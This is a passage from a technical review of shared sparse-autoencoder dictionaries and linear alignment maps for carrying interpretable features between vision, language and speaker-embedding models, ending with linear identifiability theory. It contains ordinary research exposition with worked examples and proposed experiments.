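Equal counts do not mean that a latent fires on the same inputs, so Thasarathan and colleagues also counted co-fires, the image patches on which it fires in all three models. They compared this count with the latent's importance, measured as

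energy = ‖z̄d‖²

where z̄ is the latent's average activation and d is its direction. The correlation was 0.63 over all latents and 0.89 among those with at least 1,000 co-fires. Thasarathan and colleagues conclude that the most important concepts are also highly universal.

Part of this link arises because both measures increase with how often a latent fires. For example, two latents might be equally strong when active and co-fire in half of their firings. If one fires 100 times and the other 1,000 times, they have 50 and 500 co-fires. The second latent's average activation is ten times as high, so its energy is 100 times as high. It looks both more universal and more important, although the models share the two latents equally. The proportion of firings that are co-fires is a fairer measure. It was between 50% and 80% for roughly the top 100 latents by energy and then declined gradually,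 so the link probably holds in a weaker form.

Some latents fire only in DINOv2. They respond to converging perspective lines, scenes tilted to the left or right, depth, and the corners and top faces of boxes. This fits DINOv2's training, which rewards consistent representations of different views and crops of an image. SigLIP has latents that respond to both an object and its written name, such as a star shape and the word "star".

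Thasarathan and colleagues also trained a separate SAE on each model and matched its directions one to one with those of the universal SAE. Only matches with a cosine similarity above 0.5 counted, and 38% of universal latents had one for ViT, 26% for DINOv2 and 23% for SigLIP, while random directions had none. They interpret the low overlap as evidence that joint training finds concepts that separate training misses. But two SAEs trained separately on the same model can also differ substantially, as Paulo and Belrose found for language models. Measuring how much of the difference comes from joint training would require a second separate SAE for each vision model.

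### SPARC

A universal SAE does not force two models to activate the same latents when each is encoded separately. *SPARC* (Nasiri-Sarvi, Rivaz and Hosseini, 2025) adds that constraint. It encodes each model's vector separately, sums the raw activations, and applies a single TopK to the sum to select which latents stay active in all the models. Each model keeps its own activation strengths. The loss also has a cross-reconstruction term, which measures how well each model's activations reconstruct the others' vectors.

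Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues trained 8,192 latents on DINO and on the image and text encoders of CLIP, which learned to match pictures with captions. For each latent and encoder, they took the 50 test examples with the highest activations and counted the labels attached to those images. They then compared the counts a and b for two encoders by the Jaccard similarity,

J = Σ_c min(a_c, b_c) / Σ_c max(a_c, b_c)

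where c runs over the labels. The average for SPARC was 0.80, compared with 0.22 for a universal SAE. Removing parts of the method shows where the difference comes from.

| Selection of active latents | Cross-reconstruction | Jaccard similarity |
|---|---|---|
| shared | yes | 0.80 |
| shared | no | 0.73 |
| separate for each encoder | yes | 0.26 |
| separate for each encoder | no | 0.17 |

Shared selection accounts for most of the score, partly because of how the test is designed. If the rule selects a latent on only 60 examples, each encoder's top 50 must come from those 60, so any two encoders share at least 40 even if their activation strengths are unrelated. This guaranteed overlap shrinks for latents that fire more often, but in this test no encoder ever selects latents without the others.

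Shared selection has a smaller advantage on a task outside the training objective. Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues used the latents to find the parts of an image that match a caption. Their image model was DINO, although it learned only from images. The overlap with the correct regions was 0.143 with shared selection and 0.129 with separate selection, while CLIP's own image and text vectors reached 0.157. The shared latents are evidently useful, but shared selection adds much less than the jump from 0.26 to 0.80 suggests.

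In both universal SAEs and SPARC, a given latent, such as latent 40, has a different direction in each model. In *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, Zhu and Luo (2026) object that this aligns only the index numbers. They project all the models' vectors into spaces of the same size and use one encoder and one shared set of directions. Each model also has a private set of directions for what the shared ones miss. On ViT, SigLIP and DINOv2, the shared directions explained about 54% of the variance, and adding the private ones raised this to 60%.

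Zhu and Luo compare their 54% with 41% for SPARC and 20% for a universal SAE, but the comparison is uneven. Their figure comes from reconstructing a model's vectors from that model's own activations, while the other two figures use activations from a different model. In a more direct test, they used one model's shared reconstruction of an image to search for the same image among 50,000 in another model. The success rate was up to 100 times that of random guessing, but still low.

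### SharedSAE

Ognev and colleagues' SharedSAE extends SPARC's design to language models and makes it usable with one model at a time. They trained a dictionary of 32,768 latents, with 128 active at once, on four models of about a billion parameters each from the Qwen3, Llama 3.2, OLMo 2 and Gemma 3 families.

These models have different tokenizers, so Ognev and colleagues first aligned their vectors. If one tokenizer treats "1989" as a single token and another splits it into "198" and "9", the procedure extends the second window until both contain "1989". It then takes each model's vector at the last token of its window, after the model has processed the whole window. About 93% of the 4 million windows needed no extension. The few failures were mainly long strings of digits and text in scripts such as Khmer.

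The choice of active latents starts from each model's activations aₘ, which its own encoder computes. Ognev and colleagues divide these by their length before adding them up:

active latents = TopK( Σₘ aₘ / ‖aₘ‖ )

This normalization gives each model equal weight in the sum used to select latents. Suppose k = 1, and the activations of three latents are (4, 3, 0) in model A and (0, 300, 400) in model B. The raw sum is (4, 303, 400), so latent 3 is selected although it is inactive in A. After normalization, the activations are (0.8, 0.6, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Their sum is (0.8, 1.2, 0.8), so latent 2 is selected because it is active in both models. The typical vector lengths of the four models here differ by a factor of about 1,000, and without normalization Gemma alone contributed 93% of the sum.

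In half of the training steps, the activations of one randomly chosen model determine which latents are active for all four models. This prepares the SAE for use with a single model. An early version trained without these steps explained only 16% of the variance in Gemma's vectors when it selected latents using Gemma's vectors alone. With these steps, the SAE explained 73%.

The loss combines two kinds of reconstruction error:

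L = (1/N) Σₘ e(xₘ, x̂ₘ) + [λ / (N(N − 1))] Σₘ≠ₙ e(xₙ, x̂ₘ→ₙ)

Here N is the number of models, e(x, x̂) = ‖x − x̂‖²/‖x‖², and x̂ₘ→ₙ is the reconstruction of model n's vector from model m's activations, rescaled to the right length. Ognev and colleagues set λ to 1 and add a small term that revives dead latents. The cross-reconstruction term ties each latent's strength in one model to its strength in the others. Removing it from an early version hardly changed each model's reconstruction of its own vectors but lowered the median correlation between models from 0.87 to 0.70.

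### Results on four language models

The table compares SharedSAE with separate SAEs and with the three earlier designs, which Ognev and colleagues retrained on the same text. All figures except those for the separate SAEs are for a shared dictionary that receives vectors from only one model at a time. "Loss recovered" measures how well the model still predicts text when the reconstruction replaces its own vectors, where 0% is the result with the average vector and 100% is the result with the original vectors. The last column is the median correlation between a latent's activations in two models. For separate SAEs, it pairs each latent with its best match in the other model's SAE.

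| Dictionary | Variance explained | Loss recovered | Correlation between models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate SAEs | 0.831 | 96.3% | 0.43 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 95.7% | 0.79 |
| Universal SAE | 0.760 | 92.5% | 0.00 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 77.0% | 0.00 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | 88.2% | – |

Sharing the dictionary reduces explained variance by 3.4%, but the correlation is 1.8 times that of post-hoc matching. The correlation is even slightly higher than the 0.77 that Ognev and colleagues measured between two SAEs trained on Qwen3 from different seeds. A shared dictionary divides information the same way for every model, which separate SAEs may not do.

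SPARC performed better than its median of zero suggests. When each model selected latents independently, Gemma used about 7,700 and OLMo about 31,100. In pairs with Gemma, the median correlation was between 0.74 and 0.77 because the calculation included only frequently used latents. In the other pairs, thousands of rarely used latents lowered the median. Universal SAEs and SPARC were also designed for other kinds of model, so better settings might improve their results.

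Ognev and colleagues then counted how many models use each latent. They had each model select latents on its own for 100,000 tokens, and counted a latent as used if the model selected it on at least 0.1% of those tokens. By this standard, 10,776 latents were used by all four models, 1,650 by two or three, and 1,144 by only one. Nearly all the rest, 19,190 latents, fell below the threshold in every model. So 79% of the latents used by at least one model were used by all four.

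Many latents seemed specific to one model only because of the sample. In an earlier count on 20,000 tokens, 1,397 latents were specific to a single model. On the larger sample, only 305 of these still were, while 497 were shared and 593 fell below the threshold. The TopK step keeps only the 128 strongest latents, so a latent can respond in a model without ever being selected there. Ognev and colleagues therefore took the 66 single-model latents with the least evidence of sharing and examined their activations before this step. Only 24 responded in just one model, which was Gemma for 21 of them.

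This is much more sharing than Aparin and colleagues found between HuBERT and Whisper, but the two results measure different things. They looked for latents that appeared in both of two independently trained SAEs. A shared dictionary starts with the same latents for every model and is trained to make each latent work for all of them.

### Adding a model to a finished dictionary

SharedSAE can also be extended to a model that was not part of the original training. Ognev and colleagues freeze the original models' encoders and decoders and train only the new model's encoder, decoder and offsets, so existing latents keep their labels. The original models' activations determine the active latents in half of the training steps, and the new model's activations determine them in the other half.

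To test this, they trained the dictionary on three of the four models and then added the fourth. When selecting latents alone, each added model reached 97% to 98% of the variance explained by its own separate SAE. Its activations correlated with those of the other models as well as if it had been included from the start. Hunyuan-1.8B, from another company, reached 101%. Qwen3.5-2B, whose architecture is partly different, reached 97%, but only 43% if it never selected latents alone during training.

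Adding one of the four models took less than an hour on a single graphics processor. If speaker models behaved similarly, someone who had labelled a dictionary for TitaNet and ECAPA-TDNN could add a new speaker model without repeating the labelling.

*One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) uses small adapters to convert the vectors of several language models into one common space, where a single SAE with 32,768 latents works for all of them. Measured by how well the models still predict text, the shared SAE keeps 93.8% to 98.8% of the benefit of separate SAEs. It also works on OLMo, which was not used to train the SAE.

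### Does joint training create the agreement?

SharedSAE may agree across models only because it is trained to. The shared selection makes latents fire together, and the cross-reconstruction term makes their strengths match. Measuring selection and strength afterwards would then show that training worked, not that the models already had features in common. Ognev and colleagues use three criteria, the latents' selection, strength and meaning, and acknowledge that training optimizes the first two.

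They first reply by letting each model select its latents alone. On an average token, 59 of the 128 latents were the same in all four models, compared with about 3 by chance. The simplest form of the objection, that shared selection forces the latents to coincide during the test, applies to SPARC's score of 0.80 but not to this result. But the encoders were still trained jointly, and half of the training steps taught them to select latents that also suit the other models.

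The second reply is that descriptions were not compared during training. Ognev and colleagues labeled each of 90 latents using the passages that activated it most in one model, then did the same for the other three models without looking at the earlier labels. For 88 of the 90 latents, all four labels named the same concept. However, the latents came from a group chosen partly because their activations correlated well across models. Similar labels are also likely because labels depend on which passages activate a latent, and in a typical pair of models about 31 of a latent's top 50 positions in the text are the same. The result confirms that the shared latents are meaningful, but it is not independent of the agreement in activations.

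A broader sample of 100 latents gave weaker results. Automatic labels were clear enough to keep in only 10.6% of cases, compared with 4.1% to 10.2% for separate SAEs. Labels that were clear in at least one model had an average clarity score of 0.85 across all four models.

Causal effects are a better test, because training did not optimize them and they do not follow directly from firing on the same text. Ognev and colleagues added a latent's direction to each model's vectors and listed the 30 tokens whose probability rose most. The median overlap between two models was 0.19, compared with zero for mismatched latents. This may understate the agreement, because it does not count translations. A geology latent promoted English words such as "sedimentary" in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3. When they steered 12 latents at their natural strength, the share of generated texts containing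 the intended concept rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, while random latents changed it by at most 4 points. Latents that only detect a particular token, such as the name of a month, did not have this effect.

Another result is hard to attribute to joint training alone. Ognev and colleagues computed latents from one model, decoded them into another model's vectors, and had the second model predict new text using those vectors. This recovered 94% of the loss on average, compared with 95% to 97% for the second model's own latents. If the two models represented unrelated information, joint training could not make one model's vectors predict the other's on new text. The agreement also held on Wikipedia articles, where the median correlation was 0.72.

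These results show that the four models have a great deal of information in common, but not that SAEs trained separately on each model would divide it into the same features. For example, Lin and Xia could read the key of a piece from the music model MusicFM's vectors with a linear probe, but found no SAE latents for it. A shared dictionary could probably give MusicFM a key latent, because the dictionary's encoder, like a probe, can combine any directions in the vector. That latent would be accurate and usable, but MusicFM's own SAE would not have found it.

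Joint training can also merge two different features that happen to occur together, such as Spanish speech in one model and a hum on the line in another. Cross-reconstruction would reward this pairing, and having each model select latents on its own would not reveal it if the test used calls similar to the training data.

Adding a new model to a frozen dictionary limits the problem, because the new model cannot change what the latents mean in the original models. But its encoder still learns to match the original models' selection of latents. Adding an untrained network in the same way would show how much agreement a flexible encoder can produce when the network has no learned features.

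### A shared dictionary for speaker models

Ognev and colleagues tested only language models, but their method would be simpler to apply to speaker models, because a whole clip replaces the text window and needs no alignment. A researcher could run the same recordings through TitaNet, ECAPA-TDNN and the x-vector network, subtract each model's average vector, and train one shared dictionary. Each model would have its own encoder and decoder, so the different vector sizes (192 and 512) would not matter.

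With 1,000 latents, the encoder and decoder for TitaNet would have about 385,000 parameters. SharedSAE has 478 million in total and took about four hours to train, so training dozens of speaker dictionaries from different seeds should be practical. If 20 latents were active at once, a dataset the size of Pluth and colleagues' 1.1 million clips would activate each latent about 22,000 times on average, compared with about 15,000 for SharedSAE. But those clips come from only 29,000 speakers, so a latent for a voice quality found in one person in a thousand would depend on about 29 people. The test set should contain speakers who are not in the training set. Otherwise, latents that respond to particular individuals could be mistaken for general features.

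The cross-reconstruction term would favour whatever all the models represent well, which for speaker models is mainly the speaker's identity. The dictionary could capture hold music poorly, because a model trained on celebrity videos may not represent it well. Private latents like those Zhu and Luo use would allow a hold-music feature specific to the telephone version of TitaNet. They would also make it easier to check a claim that a feature exists in only one model.

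Three controls would help separate common features from the effects of joint training:

- **Shuffled clips.** Train a dictionary on pairs in which TitaNet's vector comes from one clip and ECAPA-TDNN's from another. Any agreement that remains on correctly paired test clips comes from the method.
- **Two seeds of one model.** Train a dictionary on two copies of ECAPA-TDNN that differ only in their seed. This gives a realistic upper limit for the agreement between different speaker models.
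- **Separate SAEs.** Check whether a shared latent also appears in SAEs trained on each model alone. If a Spanish latent turns up in most separate SAEs for both TitaNet and ECAPA-TDNN, joint training did not create it.

The test clips should also include English speech from native Spanish speakers, because a shared latent could track the Spanish language in one model and a Spanish accent in the other.

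## Can a feature be carried from one speaker model to another by a map?

An alignment map uses a finished dictionary without changing it, while a shared dictionary has to learn its latents for all the models together. A researcher runs the same clips through two models, fits the map to the paired embeddings, and applies it to a feature's direction. The second model needs no SAE of its own, so there is no risk of missing the feature because that SAE was trained with an unlucky seed. SharedSAE's cross-reconstruction term trains a similar translation, but only as part of the dictionary.

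### Fitting a map from paired clips

Let x be a clip's embedding in model A and y the same clip's embedding in model B. A linear map with an offset has the form

y ≈ Mx + c

To fit M, first subtract each model's average embedding. Let Sₓₓ be the sum of xxᵀ over all clips and Sᵧₓ the sum of yxᵀ. The least-squares solution, which has the smallest total squared error, is

M = Sᵧₓ Sₓₓ⁻¹

and c then makes A's average land on B's average. With few clips the inverse is unstable, so researchers often add a small multiple of the identity matrix to Sₓₓ, which is called ridge regression.

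The Procrustes solution allows only rotations and reflections. It factors Sᵧₓ into UΣVᵀ, where U and V are rotations or reflections and Σ holds the amounts of stretching, and then drops the stretching:

R = UVᵀ

*Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) uses the same formula inside a single language model. Here is a small example with four clips:

| Clip | Model A | Model B |
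|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 0) | (5, 7) |
| 2 | (−1, 0) | (5, 3) |
| 3 | (0, 1) | (4, 5) |
| 4 | (0, −1) | (6, 5) |

A's average is (0, 0) and B's is (5, 5). The least-squares M has rows (0, −1) and (2, 0), so it rotates points by a quarter turn and then doubles the second coordinate. With c = (5, 5), the map fits all four clips exactly. Procrustes gives the same quarter turn but does not allow stretching, so its predictions for clips 1 and 2 are each off by a distance of 1.

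Real speaker models probably differ by more than a rotation. In *Understanding Hyperspherical Geometry of ECAPA-TDNN Embedding* (Abrassart, Obin and Roebel, 2026), the authors trained ECAPA-TDNN with different values of the scale s in the angular margin loss. They then measured how evenly the training speakers' weight vectors spread over the 192 dimensions:

effective dimension = (Σᵢ λᵢ)² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

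Here λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the weight vectors' scatter matrix. The effective dimension was 15 at s = 1, 139 at s = 10, 166 at s = 20 and 177 at s = 30. Rotation doesn't change the effective dimension, so no rotation could turn the vectors at s = 1 into those at s = 30. However, s = 1 is an extreme setting, and the sets at 20 and 30 are much more alike. These figures also describe the weight vectors, not the embeddings, although the loss ties the two together.

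The weight vectors clustered by gender, even though the training labels did not include it. When Abrassart and colleagues trained ECAPA-TDNN jointly with a voice-conversion system at s = 30, 89% of a speaker's ten nearest neighbours had the same gender. A map could preserve this coarse structure and carry a gender direction well, yet lose finer features.

### Directions and points travel differently

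An embedding is a point, and the map sends it to Mx + c. A latent's decoder direction d is a displacement from one point to another, so the offset cancels:

[M(x + d) + c] − [Mx + c] = Md

Suppose A's Spanish direction in the example is (0.6, 0.8). The map turns it into (−0.8, 1.2). Adding the offset by mistake would give (4.2, 6.2), which points mainly towards B's average embedding. Its cosine with the correct direction is only 0.38.

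A latent also has an encoder direction w, which reads the embedding through the dot product wᵀx. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, explain that reading directions need the map from B back to A. If x ≈ Ny + n, then

wᵀx ≈ (Nᵀw)ᵀy + wᵀn

so w becomes Nᵀw in model B. In the example, N is the inverse of M, and an encoder direction of (0.6, 0.8) becomes (−0.8, 0.3). Its dot product with the carried decoder direction is 1, just as in model A.

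Using Md for both jobs would cause false alarms. For example, an unrelated feature of A with the direction (0.8, −0.6), perpendicular to the Spanish one, maps to (0.6, 1.6) in B. Its dot product with the correct encoder direction is 0, but its dot product with Md is 1.44. With a pure rotation, the two rules give the same vector, so using Md for both jobs doesn't cause this problem.

If the map F is not linear, the displacement F(x + d) − F(x) depends on the starting point x. For example, the map F(x₁, x₂) = (x₁, max(0, x₂)) contains a single ReLU. It leaves a step of (0, 1) from the point (0, 1) unchanged, but turns the same step from (0, −2) into (0, 0). The feature then has no single direction in model B. A researcher could average the displacements over many clips, but the average means little if they differ widely. Dividing every embedding by its length, as is common in speaker verification,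 is also nonlinear, so it is safer to fit the map before normalizing.

### Amazon's translation between speaker models

The main evidence on speaker models comes from work on keeping stored voice profiles usable when engineers replace the model. A voice assistant stores a profile of each user's voice, averaged from a few enrolment recordings, and the new model's embeddings are incompatible with it. *Towards Lightweight Applications* (2021) avoided this by aligning a large and a small model during training. A patent application from Pindrop, *Speaker Embedding Conversion for Backward and Cross-Channel Compatability* (Chen and Khoury, 2023), describes a converter for stored voiceprints.

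Gao, Desplanques and colleagues (2024), in *Post-Training Embedding Alignment for Decoupling Enrollment and Runtime Speaker Recognition Models*, aligned models whose training had already finished. They call the method Neural Embedding Speaker Space Alignment (NESSA). All four of their models are LSTMs, networks that read a recording frame by frame and keep a running memory, and all produce 400 numbers per recording. Gao and colleagues tested two pairs:

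- **Different losses and data.** The old model has three layers and learned by contrasting speakers with one another. The new one has four layers, a binary cross-entropy loss and another large dataset.
- **Same loss and data.** Both models have three layers, but training of the old one stopped early. The new one started from a different seed and trained fully.

NESSA's mapper is a three-layer network with ReLUs, trained to turn one model's embedding of a speaker into the other's. The alignment data came from 200,000 speakers. Without alignment, comparing profiles from one model with recordings from the other was not significantly better than guessing.

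The table gives the percentage reduction in false rejects relative to using the old model throughout. Negative numbers mean more false rejects. The three values in each cell are for false accept rates of 12.5%, 5% and 2%.

| Method | Different losses and data | Same loss and data |
|---|---|---|
| New model for profiles and recordings | 11.1 / 8.6 / 5.4 | 63.6 / 62.7 / 58.8 |
| Similarity to 200,000 shared speakers | −504.9 / −488.9 / −461.2 | −64.2 / −67.0 / −72.4 |
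| NESSA, new recordings into the old space | −1.4 / −2.4 / −3.5 | 6.9 / 4.3 / 4.6 |
| NESSA, old profiles into the new space | 6.0 / 4.1 / 1.5 | 37.6 / 36.1 / 32.2 |
| NESSA, both into an adjusted space | 11.4 / 11.5 / 7.3 | 43.6 / 40.9 / 35.5 |

Gao and colleagues report that NESSA recovers at least 60% of the gain from a full update. That figure comes from the last method, which uses two networks and is also trained to tell speakers apart. It recovers 60% to 69% of the gain in the second pair and more than 100% in the first. The alignment data came from the same kind of recordings as the test, and they think this let the networks partly fine-tune the speaker representation. If so, some of the gain comes from better recognition rather than translation. Moving old profiles into the new space is a cleaner test of translation, because the network learns only to reproduce the new model's vectors.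 This method recovers 55% to 59% of the gain in the second pair and 27% to 54% in the first.

Scoring by similarity to shared speakers fails badly. This method describes each recording by its similarity to the profiles of a fixed set of speakers, computed separately in each model. The resulting similarity scores should be comparable between models even though the models' coordinates differ. In the first pair, false rejects rose about sixfold, and increasing the set from 1,000 to 200,000 speakers hardly helped. Most of this rise may come from using similarity scores at all, since false rejects already tripled when Gao and colleagues used them with the old model alone.

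The failure also says little about linear maps in general. Let the rows of Wₐ and W_b hold the shared speakers' profiles in models A and B. Before normalisation, the score for a profile e and a recording r is

(Wₐe)ᵀ(W_b r) = eᵀ(WₐᵀW_b)r

Apart from centring, the matrix in the middle is the transpose of Sᵧₓ, the matrix Procrustes starts from. Procrustes removes the stretching from that matrix, but shared-speaker scoring keeps it, so the few directions in which speakers differ most can dominate the score. Gao and colleagues report no least-squares or Procrustes result, so it is unknown whether these models needed a nonlinear mapper. This matters because only a linear mapper would give each feature a single direction.

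Even a perfect result would show only that the map can translate speaker identity. Suppose model A represents a clip as s + 0.75d, where s is the voice and d is the direction for Spanish, and model B represents it as s alone. A map from A to B can send d to zero and still translate every speaker perfectly. This loss would not lower verification scores and might even raise them. No follow-up that applies such a map to single features appears to have been published by early December 2026.

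### Canonical correlation between i-vectors and x-vectors

An earlier study compared two kinds of speaker vector with a linear method. The i-vector, the standard before neural embeddings, comes from a statistical model of how a recording's sounds deviate from average speech. Xu, Das and colleagues (2018), in *Generative X-Vectors for Text-Independent Speaker Verification*, computed i-vectors of 600 numbers and x-vectors of 512 for the same recordings and related them by canonical correlation analysis. This is the second step of SVCCA. It finds the first pair of weights, a and b, by solving

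maximise aᵀCₓᵧb, subject to aᵀCₓa = 1 and bᵀCᵧb = 1

where Cₓ and Cᵧ are the covariances within each kind of vector and Cₓᵧ is the covariance between them.

Replacing x-vectors with their 512 weighted sums lowered the EER from 2.96% to 1.51% on long recordings, and from 11.51% to 8.93% when both recordings lasted ten seconds. The same change did not help i-vectors, whose EER on long recordings went from 2.20% to 2.23%.

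The new x-vectors contain exactly the same information as the old ones, because the constraints make the 512 × 512 weight matrix invertible. Xu and colleagues describe the new vectors as including information from the i-vector model, but the improvement must come from how later steps, such as length normalisation, treat the rescaled numbers.

Xu and colleagues do not report the canonical correlations themselves, which would be more informative. A list of them for TitaNet and ECAPA-TDNN would show how many dimensions the two models share, regardless of the coordinates each model uses. The list would have to be computed from many clips, because with fewer than 384, even two unrelated 192-dimensional models have at least one canonical correlation of exactly 1.

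### Moving latents and steering vectors between language models

Researchers have carried single features through linear maps in language models. *Word Embeddings Are Steers for Language Models* (2023) moved a steering matrix from GPT2-large to models of other sizes. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved whole SAEs between a smaller and a larger model of the same family. They fitted a map in each direction together, with a penalty when the two maps failed to undo each other. An SAE for the larger model then maps the vector down, applies the smaller model's SAE, and maps the result back up. Because both maps are linear apart from their offsets, these steps combine into a single SAE with encoder EN and decoder MD, where N and M are the matrices that map down and up, and E and D are the smaller SAE's encoder and decoder.

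The carried SAEs reconstructed activations much less accurately than the originals did in their own models. Unexplained variance rose from 17% to 52% between two Pythia models, from 11% to 39% between two GPT-2 models, and from 21% to 42% between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. One reason is that a carried dictionary spans no more dimensions than the smaller model has. TitaNet and ECAPA-TDNN both have 192 dimensions, so this limit would not apply to them.

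Chen and colleagues also carried steering vectors that make a model answer in another language from one model to another. The table shows the share of answers in the target language for six of the 20 languages. Without steering, this share was at most 1%.

| Language | 2B, own vector | 2B, vector from 9B | 9B, own vector | 9B, vector from 2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 81% | 79% | 85% | 83% |
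| Spanish | 74% | 69% | 80% | 69% |
| French | 83% | 77% | 9% | 69% |
| Swedish | 69% | 48% | 79% | 31% |
| Greek | 85% | 48% | 87% | 4% |
| Hungarian | 72% | 6% | 2% | 1% |

Spanish transfers well in both directions, but Greek barely transfers to the larger model. Languages that were more common in a sample of the web text used to fit the maps tended to transfer better. A least-squares fit is only weakly constrained in directions along which few inputs vary. *Are All Models Multimodal?* (2026) similarly reports that linear bridges connect frozen models only within their training subspaces. In the French row, the carried vector worked far better than the 9B model's own, so the native vector isn't always a good standard for judging a carried one.

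These models share a family and a tokenizer. Sadeghi and Becker tested models from different families: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3.5 9B and Gemma 3 12B. They fitted ridge maps on 12,800 neutral texts and used them to carry directions for truthfulness and positive sentiment between models. A carried probe kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. Carried steering directions kept 44% to 93% of the effect, and did worse than the probe in 11 of 12 cases. The comparison somewhat favors probes, because AUROC changes little near its maximum. On a scale without that ceiling, probes did better in nine cases.

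When Sadeghi and Becker carried probes into Gemma with the forward map, which is the rule for steering directions, the probes kept at most 17% of their performance. With the correct rule for probes, they kept 86% to 91%. A Procrustes map, for which the two rules are the same, did about as well as the correct rule in 10 of the 12 cases.

A direction carried over from another model can also steer the target model without matching the target's own direction for that feature. Two sentiment directions carried into Gemma had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own steering direction, yet produced 72% and 70% of its effect. So successful steering is weak evidence that two models represent a feature along corresponding directions. In other cases, part of the loss may come from the maps, which explained 48% to 70% of the variance on neutral text but only 13% to 47% on the texts about truthfulness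 and sentiment.

### Translating text embeddings without paired data

All these maps require the same inputs in both models. Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, avoided this requirement for text embeddings, which condense a whole passage into one vector. They trained their method, vec2vec, on a million passages embedded by one model and a million different passages embedded by the other. It converts both sets into a common space and back. Training rewards translations that resemble the target model's own embeddings, return close to the original when translated back, and preserve the similarities between passages.

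Jha and colleagues tested each translated embedding by finding the nearest of 8,192 genuine embeddings in the target model. Between models built on different base networks, the nearest one belonged to the right passage in 82% to 100% of cases, and the average cosine with the correct embedding was 0.74 to 0.87. The highest cosine overall, 0.92, was for two models with the same type of base network, but that pair is a poor test because the original vectors found the right passage without translation.

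Accuracy fell to between 1% and 60% on medical records for models with different base networks, and to between 0% and 72% for translations to or from CLIP. In one pair of models, accuracy also fell with less data, from 92% with a million embeddings from the source model to 81% with 50,000 and 1% with 10,000.

Similarities between passages evidently have enough structure in common across two embedding spaces for vec2vec to align them without any matched pairs. But its translator is nonlinear, so a feature does not map to a single direction in the new space. *mini-vec2vec* (2025) uses linear transformations, so it would suit features better. Neither method is necessary for speaker models with public weights, because anyone can run the same clips through both models to get matched pairs.

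### Carrying TitaNet's Spanish direction into ECAPA-TDNN

Nobody appears to have tried the corresponding experiment on speaker models, although it would take little compute, since a 192 × 192 map has only 36,864 entries. Linear identifiability also gives some theoretical reason to hope that a linear map would fit. Both models were trained with an additive angular margin loss, and according to *Speaker Retrieval in the Wild* (2025), TitaNet's embedding is the output of the linear layer just before the classifier.

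A researcher would run clips from several thousand speakers through both models and fit M and N, keeping some speakers aside. The Spanish latent's encoder direction would go through Nᵀ, and its precision and recall on ECAPA-TDNN embeddings would show whether it still detects Spanish. The decoder direction d would go through M. To remove Spanish from an ECAPA-TDNN embedding y, the researcher would compute

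y′ = y − zMd

where z is the latent's activation in TitaNet on the same clip. This makes the change in ECAPA-TDNN that corresponds to setting the latent to zero in TitaNet. The Spanish-minus-English similarity score that Pluth and colleagues used would show whether it worked. For comparison, the researcher could remove a random direction of the same length, and also ECAPA-TDNN's own average difference between Spanish and English.

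Speaker identity should be checked separately on Spanish clips, since z should be near zero on English ones. Ideally, the clips would come from bilingual speakers, whose steered Spanish embeddings should be at least as close to their English ones as they were before steering. The EER on pairs of Spanish clips should not rise either. In *An Exploration of ECAPA-TDNN and x-vector Speaker Representations*, Kunešová, Hanzlíček and Matoušek (2025) compared a voice's distance to other recordings of the same person with its distance to the second most similar speaker. By this measure, a steered embedding that ends up closer to another speaker than to its own has lost the speaker's identity. Kunešová and colleagues also found that different speaker models give partly different results on which synthetic voices resemble their targets. But a steered embedding has no audio to run through another model,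 so it could be checked only with ECAPA-TDNN.

If the clips used to fit the map include many Spanish ones, least squares can learn the shift from English to Spanish directly, and the carried direction then succeeds partly because of the choice of clips. Sadeghi and Becker avoided this problem by fitting on neutral text. The equivalent here is to fit the map on English clips alone. If a Spanish direction still worked after being carried by that map, it would be strong evidence of a common feature. But English clips may hardly vary along that direction, in which case ridge regression shrinks Md towards zero. A failure with the English-only map would therefore, by itself, be only weak evidence against a common feature.

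If the carried encoder fails to detect Spanish, a linear probe trained on labelled ECAPA-TDNN embeddings would help explain why. If the probe succeeds, the problem is in the map or TitaNet's latent. If the probe also fails, ECAPA-TDNN probably has no linear Spanish direction. If the carried encoder succeeds, the next step would be to compare Md with the decoder directions of several SAEs trained on ECAPA-TDNN. A close match in most of them would mean that the two models share the direction and that an SAE isolates it in both.

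## When does theory predict that two models share features?

Two conditions together would guarantee that TitaNet's latents have counterparts in ECAPA-TDNN. First, a linear map M would have to convert each recording's TitaNet embedding x into its ECAPA-TDNN embedding y. Second, the embeddings would need to have only one sparse decomposition. If an SAE writes x exactly as Dz, then

y = Mx = (MD)z

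so the directions MD, with the same activations z, give a sparse decomposition of y. If y has no other, a perfect SAE for ECAPA-TDNN must find this one. Theorists have studied the two conditions separately, the first as linear identifiability and the second as the uniqueness of sparse codes.

### When do two classifiers learn the same space?

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved that the first condition holds for certain pairs of classifiers. Their theorem covers models that turn a vector into probabilities with a softmax. For a speaker classifier, this means

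p(a | x) = exp(wₐ · f(x)) / Σ_b exp(w_b · f(x))

where f(x) is the embedding of recording x and wₐ is the weight vector of speaker a. The theorem requires both models to give the same probabilities for every recording. It also requires enough variety among the speakers. If the embedding has M numbers, there must be M pairs of speakers whose weight differences wₐ − w_b are linearly independent in both models, which takes at least M + 1 speakers.

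The proof compares two speakers at a time. Dividing their probabilities cancels the sum, and taking the logarithm leaves

log [ p(a | x) / p(b | x) ] = (wₐ − w_b) · f(x)

The second model, marked with a prime, gives the same probabilities, so (w′ₐ − w′_b) · f′(x) has the same value. Writing the M weight differences as the rows of two matrices, L and L′, gives

L′f′(x) = Lf(x), and so f′(x) = L′⁻¹L f(x)

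The matrix L′⁻¹L does not depend on the recording, so a single linear map converts every embedding. Here is an example with three speakers and two-number embeddings:

| Speaker | Weights, model A | Weights, model B |
|---|---|---|
| a | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| b | (1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| c | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |

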